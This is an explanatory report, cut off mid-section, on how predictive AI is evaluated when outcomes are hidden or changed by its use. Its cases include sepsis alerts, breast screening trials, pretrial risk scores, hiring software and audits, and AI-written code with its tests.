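In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, tested how much of the model's accuracy came from the doctors. Using 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, they calculated the AUC three times, each time cutting off the model's predictions at an earlier point.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
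|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that doctors had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of action were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and then receive an alert for the sepsis they already suspected.

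But leaked suspicion doesn't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders as an input, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Hospitals have less information about a patient early in a stay, so prediction is harder for any model. The safest conclusion is that the original Epic model gave Michigan's doctors almost no warning they didn't already have.

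The Becker's article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports Epic's response that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes. One such study, by Cull and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider that study open to serious bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and staff may have begun to spot milder cases. Recording more mild cases lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved. For example, if a hospital records 100 sepsis patients one year and 150 the next, and 20 die each year, the death rate falls from 20% to 13%.

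Staff who receive many false alarms may stop looking at the alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, partly because of their workload.

### The revised model in 2025 and 2026

All of this concerns the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

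Wong, who had led the 2021 study, and colleagues tested the new version on about 227,000 visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 in their silent test, with little or no drop when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, and they don't address that drop in their discussion. The new model probably detects some sepsis before doctors do, which nobody had shown for the old one at Michigan.

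False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold scores ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's could set its own far too high or too low. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

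*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many researchers judge sepsis models by a single score per patient, such as the highest of the stay. This makes the models look more accurate. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 per visit, but 0.76 when they evaluated every prediction separately by whether sepsis followed later in the stay. The second figure is more useful to a nurse deciding how to respond to the latest score.

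Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Neither team measured whether fewer patients died.

### TREWS: prompt and late responders

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied deaths using their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between the patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic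 Shock Metabolism* gives an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 5.1 points and a relative reduction of 18.7%. That works out to about 14 deaths per 100 patients with confirmation within three hours and nearly 18 without it.

In the study, clinicians responded to many alerts in ordinary practice, and patients whose clinicians responded promptly did better. The study cannot show that prompt responses caused the better outcomes, because nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond early or late. Doctors may confirm sepsis quickly when it is obvious and more slowly in patients who also have cancer or heart failure, who are more likely to die anyway.

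In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 500 have clear symptoms and 12% of them die, while 500 have confusing symptoms and 20% of them die. The speed of response has no effect on survival. Clinicians respond promptly to 350 of the clear cases and 150 of the confusing ones. The death rate is then 14.4% (72 of 500) among patients who received a prompt response and 17.6% (88 of 500) among those who received a late one. The 3.2-point gap arises only because clinicians responded promptly to more of the patients with clear symptoms, who were less likely to die.

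The Johns Hopkins team adjusted for severity and other recorded differences, so an error this large would need a cause that the records miss. Bias can also make a prompt response look less helpful than it is, since doctors may hurry to the sickest patients. But even if a prompt response saves lives, comparing responses to the alert does not show what the alert added, because some clinicians would have noticed the sepsis without it. Measuring that would have required a comparison with similar patients for whom no alert appeared.

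A hospital in Thailand tested a sepsis alert in a trial that randomised groups of patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, against about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment is only a proxy for survival. Three of the 11 studies in that review examined effects on care or patients, and the rest measured only the models' accuracy.

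### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A sepsis alert prompts treatment, which tends to prevent the outcome that the alert correctly predicted. Doctors also use predictions to withhold treatment, which can help cause the predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy. A model predicts who will survive for six months, and the hospital reserves the treatment for them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours respond best to radiation.

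With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 50 | 30 |
| Deaths in total | 80 | 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it placed in the better group and the share of deaths it placed in the worse group. Under the old policy, it placed 70 of 120 survivors and 50 of 80 deaths correctly, for an AUC of 0.60. Under the new policy, it placed 70 of 100 survivors and 70 of 100 deaths correctly, for an AUC of 0.70. The AUC rose because 20 more patients died, all of them in the group for which the model had predicted shorter lives.

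A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% now survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a well-calibrated model loses its calibration whenever its use changes any group's outcomes, for better or worse. So if the model stays calibrated, using it has not changed outcomes for any group. The hospital might also blame the gap on sicker patients and retrain the model on recent cases. The retrained model would predict 30% for fast-growing tumours and match the records again, which would make treating those patients look pointless.

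The proofs cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated treatments of ordinary strength in this setting and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. These results do not show that any hospital has harmed patients in this way, but real policies have the same structure. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

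*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital would never find out. A lender that refuses a whole class of applicants has the same gap in its records, but in a hospital, patients can die because of it.

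### Breast screening: biopsies and a randomised trial

Medical AI can have better ground truth than sepsis alerts do. When a radiologist or an AI system finds something suspicious on a breast X-ray, doctors can take a tissue sample, and a pathologist checks it for cancer under a microscope. This normally happens before treatment starts, so treatment cannot change the result. Women whom radiologists clear do not have biopsies, which could leave a gap like the one lenders face when they cannot see whether refused applicants would have repaid. Follow-up fills much of this gap. Cancers that screening missed often cause symptoms before the next appointment, and doctors can count these "interval cancers" within about two years.

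Between 2021 and 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial in southern Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The software scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest scores. *The Lancet* published the interval cancer results in January 2026.

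| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| X-ray readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. The interval cancer rate is a better test than extra detections, because screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. That rate was 12% lower with AI, though the range of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase of a fifth or more, as it was designed to do, but did not establish a reduction.

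The result covers one AI product and one round of screening in one region, where experienced radiologists made the final decisions. The researchers have not shown that fewer women die of breast cancer, which would require many more years and probably more women. The evidence is still much stronger than for any sepsis alert described here, because the pathologist's verdict does not depend on the AI and random assignment shows what would have happened without it.

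### Monitoring medical AI after it goes into use

Hospitals keep using the software after a trial ends, on new patients and with new equipment. American and European regulators encourage developers to plan for monitoring, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the regulators' guidance concentrates on predictive performance, which can improve while patients are being harmed. They recommend tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction gives weak evidence, since staffing, other policies and the mix of patients change too. The researchers prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model.

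Radiology has a ready supply of labels because a radiologist writes a report on almost every scan. A hospital can have a language model read each report, record whether the radiologist found a condition such as bleeding in the brain, and compare this with what the AI flagged. This costs far less than paying experts to review thousands of scans, but small errors in reading the reports can badly distort the results when a condition is rare.

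Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed. The AI catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. A language model labels the scans from their reports and is right 98% of the time, whether or not there is a bleed. It will correctly label 490 scans as bleeds and wrongly label another 190, for a total of 680. The AI flagged about 451 of those 680 scans, so it seems to catch only 66% of bleeds. A hospital might withdraw a good tool because of mistakes in the labels. A manual check of a random sample of the reports marked as bleeds would reveal the problem.

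Errors that the radiologist and the AI share are harder to find. Of the 50 bleeds that the AI missed, a radiologist who had seen its all-clear might miss 20 as well. The reports would then contain 480 bleeds, and the AI would seem to have caught 450 of them, or 94%. Reviewing only the scans on which the AI and the report disagree would save time but never find those 20. Radiologists can avoid this influence by writing their findings before they see the AI's result, but then the AI saves less time. Later scans and readmissions can reveal some of the shared misses.

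Hospitals have little tested guidance on how to run such checks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on monitoring and auditing AI systems in many industries. The studies include many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic conditions.

Wong and colleagues write that there is no standard way to deal with changes in clinicians' behaviour after a model goes into use. They could not run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently side by side because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on alerts could still randomly withhold them for patients whose scores are close to the threshold, where the benefit is most uncertain. Nurses and doctors would monitor those patients as usual, and the hospital would learn whether the alerts made a difference.

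## Hiring and pretrial release: outcomes seen only for those selected

Courts and employers, like lenders, see outcomes only for the people they select, so they lose evidence about everyone else. Hospitals, by contrast, lose evidence when treatment prevents the outcome that a model predicted. Employers also often lack an agreed definition of a good hire, unlike lenders, who agree on what a default is.

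### One hundred defendants, sixty outcomes

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. They are supposed to base this on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a crime. Many courts now give judges a risk score to help.

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases, releases 60 defendants and jails 40. Twelve of the 60 released defendants later miss a court date. Two companies each offer the court a model that labels every defendant high-risk or low-risk, and the court checks both models against its files.

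| | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Model A is right about | Model B is right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 12 | 49 | 49 |
| Jailed | 40 | 20 | 34 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 32 | 83 | 59 |

The court can fill in only the first row. Both models are correct for 82% of the released defendants, so the court has no reason to prefer either, although model A is correct for 83 of all 100 defendants and model B for 59. From the court's files alone, the total for each model could be anywhere from 49 to 89.

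Model B could fail like this if it treats a steady job as a sign of safety, which works well among released defendants. But the judge may have jailed employed defendants only when the police report mentioned something alarming that is not in the model's data, such as a plane ticket. The model would then label those defendants safe even though the judge had good reason to hold them.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how, when a judge sets bail, a defendant who pays goes home and one who can't pay may stay in jail. Whether the court ever sees an outcome can therefore depend on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's opinion.

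### Using lenient judges to test a model

Some judges release more people than others, and researchers can use this difference to recover some of the missing outcome data. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this called contraction.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 750 of 1,000, and 90 miss court. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and removes the 150 that the model ranks as riskiest. That leaves 750 people, as many as the strict judge released, and because the lenient judge released them all, court records show which of them missed court. If 70 did, the model chose better than the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

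Contraction can't test a model that would release more people than the lenient judge did. It also assumes the lenient judge isn't unusually good at noticing things the files leave out. Otherwise, the 900 are safer than other defendants with similar files, and the judge's skill makes the model look better than it is. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. It also describes a cruder fix, which assumes that a defendant whom most judges would jail would have done something wrong if released. That presumes the judges are right, which is what the researchers wanted to test.

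In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the differences between judges in records of 758,027 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the team trained a model to predict missed court dates. It used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, so the researchers could treat the assignment of cases as random.

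The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants by risk as the model did, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did. Their extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of people in the model's order would have reduced them by 20.1%. By following that order, the judges could have achieved the same 9.9% reduction while raising the detention rate by only 2.8 points.

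These figures use real outcomes, but the better-known estimates from the same paper also rely on an assumption. The researchers calculated that if the model made every decision, New York could have had about 25% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with no more missed dates. Because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like similar defendants who went free.

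Kleinberg and colleagues tested that assumption in two ways. They trained a model on defendants released by lenient judges and found that it predicted well how defendants released by stricter judges behaved, which suggests that the lenient judges had no special insight. They also calculated the gains in an implausibly harsh worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The gains shrank to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail, which is still a large improvement.

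*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that judges probably act on information missing from the recorded data, and that an evaluation that ignores this can mislead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for such information by giving a range of possible results. It gives a single figure only when it assumes that judges see nothing important beyond the recorded facts.

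### What re-arrest leaves out

The New York model predicted failure to appear in court, an unusually good outcome to predict because courts know who missed a date, even if they can't tell who fled from who forgot. In most states judges also consider whether a defendant will commit a crime. Researchers use re-arrest as a proxy for that, and re-arrests depend on where police look.

Two neighbourhoods might each have 100 released defendants, 20 of whom commit a new offence. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 10 of the 20, but they arrest only 4 in the second. A model trained on these records will put the risk at 10% in the first neighbourhood and 4% in the second, although the true rate is 20% in both. If patrols stay the same, next year's re-arrests will closely match the predictions. The model passes its backtest because the same policing shaped both the predictions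 and the outcomes.

More information can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that a risk model should use all available data, since useful facts help and useless ones do no harm. In the example, a model without the neighbourhood would correctly have given both groups the same risk. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offending.

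Headlines can also confuse missed court dates with crime. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" to mean missed court dates in their New York results, so the 25% reduction is in missed dates. In the same simulation, re-arrests fell by 11%. A model trained on murder, rape and robbery instead could have cut re-arrests for those crimes by 57% with the same number of people in jail. How good the model looks depends heavily on which outcome the court chooses, and that choice is primarily a question of values.

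### What happened when judges received scores

The New York estimates assume that judges would do whatever the model recommended. In practice, judges see a score and decide for themselves, so the benefit depends on how they respond to it.

A court can measure that with the trial D'Amour describes, in which judges see the score in a random half of cases. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 595 stay out of trouble and 105 don't. In 1,000 cases with the score, they release 720, of whom 612 stay out of trouble and 108 don't. With the score, judges mistakenly released three more people, but they also released 17 more who were safe. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of safe people, so about 17 fewer of them must have been wrongly held. The judges therefore made about 14 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases with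 the score, though nobody knows how many mistakes they made in total.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, and it now guides release decisions in dozens of places. A local formula turns it into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In the interim data, covering 1,891 hearings, judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75% when they had. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and their error rate did not change. Following the score alone would have been worse than the judges' decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model tested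 in place of the judge also did worse.

This shows that judges can read a score every day without any gain in accuracy. It doesn't contradict the New York simulation, because that model was far more complex than the Public Safety Assessment, and New York's judges had different habits and worked under different laws.

The newest randomised evidence comes from four counties in Utah. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests, with judges again receiving the Public Safety Assessment in a random half. Here the judges were much harsher than the score, which recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants. They released 18% without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 24% when they did. About 17% of defendants whose judges saw the score had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 16% of the others, a difference that could be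 due to chance.

The score changed Utah judges' decisions but didn't change Dane County's overall bail rate. In Utah, more people avoided cash bail with no clear rise in re-arrests, which is a benefit if the result holds up. It doesn't prove that the judges became better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

Utah was also unusually well suited to research because judges there decided from paper files, with no hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. There is therefore little reason to worry that a judge noticed something in the courtroom that the researchers could not see. But the trial left out an unknown number of people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read.

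Imai and colleagues think risk scores are too narrow in any case, because they estimate only what a defendant will do if released without conditions. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of re-arrest, and cash bail would cut one person's chance to 10% but leave the other's unchanged. They get the same score, though bail would help in only one case. Bail may even raise the risk for some people. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would account for these different effects, but they haven't built one for any court.

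Gains from risk scores can also fade. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and that releases rose only slightly.

### What counts as a good hire

Employers, like judges, see outcomes only for the people they select. They also have to decide which outcome to predict, because people disagree about what makes a good employee, while whether someone came to court is a matter of fact. In a call centre, one worker may answer the most calls, another may leave customers happiest, and a third may stay the longest. A model will favour different applicants depending on which of these outcomes it is trained on. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law defines a judge's aims narrowly, and they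 caution that a rule that improves one aspect of hiring does not necessarily improve hiring overall.

Researchers mostly test hiring methods by correlating applicants' scores with supervisors' ratings, and they call this correlation the method's validity. These ratings are a rough measure of performance. In a 1996 review, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlated only moderately, at about 0.52. A model can't be shown to predict performance much better than the ratings measure it.

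Hiring only high scorers makes it harder to tell whether the score predicts performance. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and a firm hires the top fifth. Among those hired, the correlation falls to about 0.2, because their scores are all high and their performance differs mostly for other reasons. The firm needs performance ratings for about 150 hires to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero with reasonable confidence. If it hires 40 people a year for that job, this takes almost four years, and by then the firm has probably changed the job or the software.

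Psychologists correct for this with a formula, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Many validity studies test current employees who were hired by some other method, so selection distorted the results less than the formula assumed. Their revised estimate for tests of general mental ability was 0.31, down from the 0.51 that textbooks had quoted for years. The revision also changed the ranking of the most studied methods, with structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, now first at 0.42.

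Few firms get even this far with their own software. They usually keep applicants' scores and performance reviews in separate systems, and the recruiter who used the score seldom sees the review, so errors can go unnoticed. If a hire does badly, the manager can blame the interview, the training or the employee. If the software ranks an excellent applicant 300th, the firm receives no complaint that it could check.

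### A large experiment with AI interviewers

The best field evidence on AI in hiring comes from an experiment in which AI interviewed applicants but made no predictions about them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

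AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. The transcripts show that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job, which may explain the extra offers.

All three gains are measured as shares of everyone who applied, so if 18% more people start and 17% more are still there a month later, those who start stay about as often as before. The AI interviews therefore found a larger number of employable applicants, which means that human interviews had been turning away people who would have been just as likely to stay. Employers normally never see how such applicants would have done, and random assignment makes this evidence believable.

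Retention is a limited measure, though. People may stay because they are good at the job or because they have nowhere else to go, and a month is a short time even in a trade where many leave quickly. Customers' opinions of the new staff would be a better test. The result is also weak evidence about software that scores or rejects applicants, because people made those decisions throughout.

### What outside checks have found

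Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalty at up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

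Few employers seem to have responded to the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a big enough part in hiring to be covered, and one that decides it doesn't has nothing to publish. Enforcement was also weak. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

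Even full compliance would not show whether the tools work. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 36 of the men and 24 of the women would do it well. Two tools each pick 40 people to interview.

| | Men picked | Women picked | Impact ratio | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that picks at random | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 12 of 40 |
| Accurate tool | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 36 of 40 |

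The random tool gets a perfect audit, while the accurate one scores below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. The employer may have good reasons to reject the accurate tool, for instance if the women did worse only because the firm had never trained any. But the audit can't distinguish a useful tool from a lottery, because it uses only the selections and the applicants' demographic groups. A city can require this audit because those data are available, whereas an accuracy test would need outcomes, which don't exist for most applicants.

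New York's audits don't cover age or disability, which are both at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, the main American lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred rejections from employers that, he says, used its screening tools. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join him, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead too, because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

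On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers decide whom to reject, and that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It says applicants describe the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data didn't include it. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

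Workday has an interest in saying all this, but the dispute shows how little a rejected applicant can see. A borrower who is refused a loan at least knows which bank made the decision. After three years of litigation, the two sides are still arguing over which applicants the software scored and have yet to settle whether the scores were right. Some lawmakers have responded by making it harder for employers to blame the software. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

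### The case against predicting people's futures

Some researchers think that no amount of auditing can fix these systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan study eight consequential uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, including pretrial risk scores and hiring software. They argue that such systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise.

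Wang and colleagues object that the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as with re-arrest, and that the people a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. A good forecast needn't lead to a good decision, they argue, since a judge can't learn from it what bail would change. They add that people's lives are hard to predict. In one competition, 160 research teams received thousands of facts about each of several thousand families and tried to predict how the children and their households would be doing at the next survey. The best entries barely improved on a simple model that used four facts. Wang and colleagues also object that people can't easily contest a score and that applicants learn to game one. They want developers to have to show that a system does no harm.

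Judges and recruiters, who would otherwise decide, don't see the missing outcomes either. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a justice system in which different judges treat similar defendants very differently. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' usual decisions, and it chose better than the judges did. The judges' departures from their usual decisions, whether caused by mood, a defendant's appearance or something else, mostly made their choices worse.

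An earlier study found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated that study with nearly identical results, but found that algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was particularly wide when participants weren't told right after each answer whether they had been correct. The original study gave its participants this immediate feedback, which judges don't get in court. However, the participants weren't judges, and the experiments could only use recorded outcomes.

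Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, as measured by how long those hires stayed.

This reply works against the view that human judgement is the safe default. It shows that human judgement may deserve less confidence than the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores deserve confidence. Errors in a shared model could also affect more employers. A recruiter's prejudice affects one employer, but more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a flaw in a shared model could affect an applicant at one employer after another. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features for itself, which would limit this risk but not rule it out. The complaint that a score is hard to contest also applies to some human decisions.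 In Utah, defendants couldn't argue with the judge about the first decision because there was no hearing.

Wang and colleagues' strongest argument may be that prediction is often unnecessary. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* that text message reminders cut missed court dates by 21% among people in New York City with summonses for minor offences, and nobody had to decide who was risky. The reminders may do less for defendants facing serious charges, but a court can test this cheaply by sending them to a random half of those defendants.

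Where someone has to choose, a court can meet the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose more easily than an employer can. A court can show its judges the score in a random half of cases, as Utah did, and compare the outcomes. An employer can interview a random sample of the applicants its software would reject, but that yields only another opinion of them, so it has to hire some to learn how they would have worked.

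## AI-written software: quick tests, late defects

A developer can run AI-written code as soon as it appears, whereas an employer waits months to learn how a new hire has turned out. A developer who accepts the code is predicting that it will do its job. Automated tests check part of that prediction within minutes, but the rest may take years to check, and nobody ever checks some of it.

### What a test checks

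A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expects. A test of a function that adds sales tax might supply a price of €100 and a rate of 20%, and check that the result is €120. Developers keep hundreds or thousands of these tests and rerun them after every change, so they soon find out if a change has broken something that used to work.

Tests serve as the ground truth for code, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. They rarely measure whether an attacker could misuse the code or whether the next developer will understand it.

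A flaw in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, shows how code can pass sensible tests and still be wrong. Django allows usernames made of letters, digits and a few symbols. It used to enforce this with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, and `$` marks the end.

| Username | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
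| alice | Accept | Accept |
| alice.b@work | Accept | Accept |
| alice smith | Reject | Reject |
| (empty) | Reject | Reject |
| alice, followed by a line break | Reject | Accept |

A developer who wrote only the first four tests would see them all pass. The fifth fails because in Python, the language Django uses, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. A website that didn't trim stray characters from its sign-up form could have two accounts that both appear as "alice", and one user could impersonate the other. Replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text, fixes the defect.

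Nothing crashes when Django accepts the bad name. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls errors like this logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A tool that looks for crashes can't recognise a wrongly accepted username unless somebody has first given it the rule.

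Adding tests helps only if someone thinks of the right one. Even with plain English letters, there are about 400 trillion valid eight-character usernames, so developers try a few typical ones. If many typical names pass, that suggests ordinary users will rarely hit a fault, but an attacker will look for a name that fails. And if the AI model that wrote the code also writes the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of `$`.

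### From seconds to years

| What is wrong | Usual wait | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| The code will not run | Seconds | The developer or the AI tool |
| It fails a test | Minutes | The developer or the AI tool |
| A reviewer rejects it | Days | The reviewer and the developer |
| It has a security hole | Months, years or never | A researcher or an attacker |
| Its design makes later changes expensive | Months, years or never | Whoever maintains it |

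Modern coding agents (AI systems that carry out a whole programming task) run their own code, read the error messages and try again. By the time a person looks at the result, the agents have removed many of the errors that show up quickly. The developer sees code that runs and passes its tests, which is reassuring, but most of the remaining errors take longer to appear.

People also rarely blame an AI tool for defects it caused that take a long time to appear. If a customer database becomes hard to change after two years, its maintainers may blame the original deadline or people who have since left. To tell whether the AI was at fault, the company would need to know which parts it wrote and how human-written code for similar jobs has aged.

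### A benchmark that wore out

AI companies long measured their models' coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a change. It passes if the change makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. The model doesn't see those tests.

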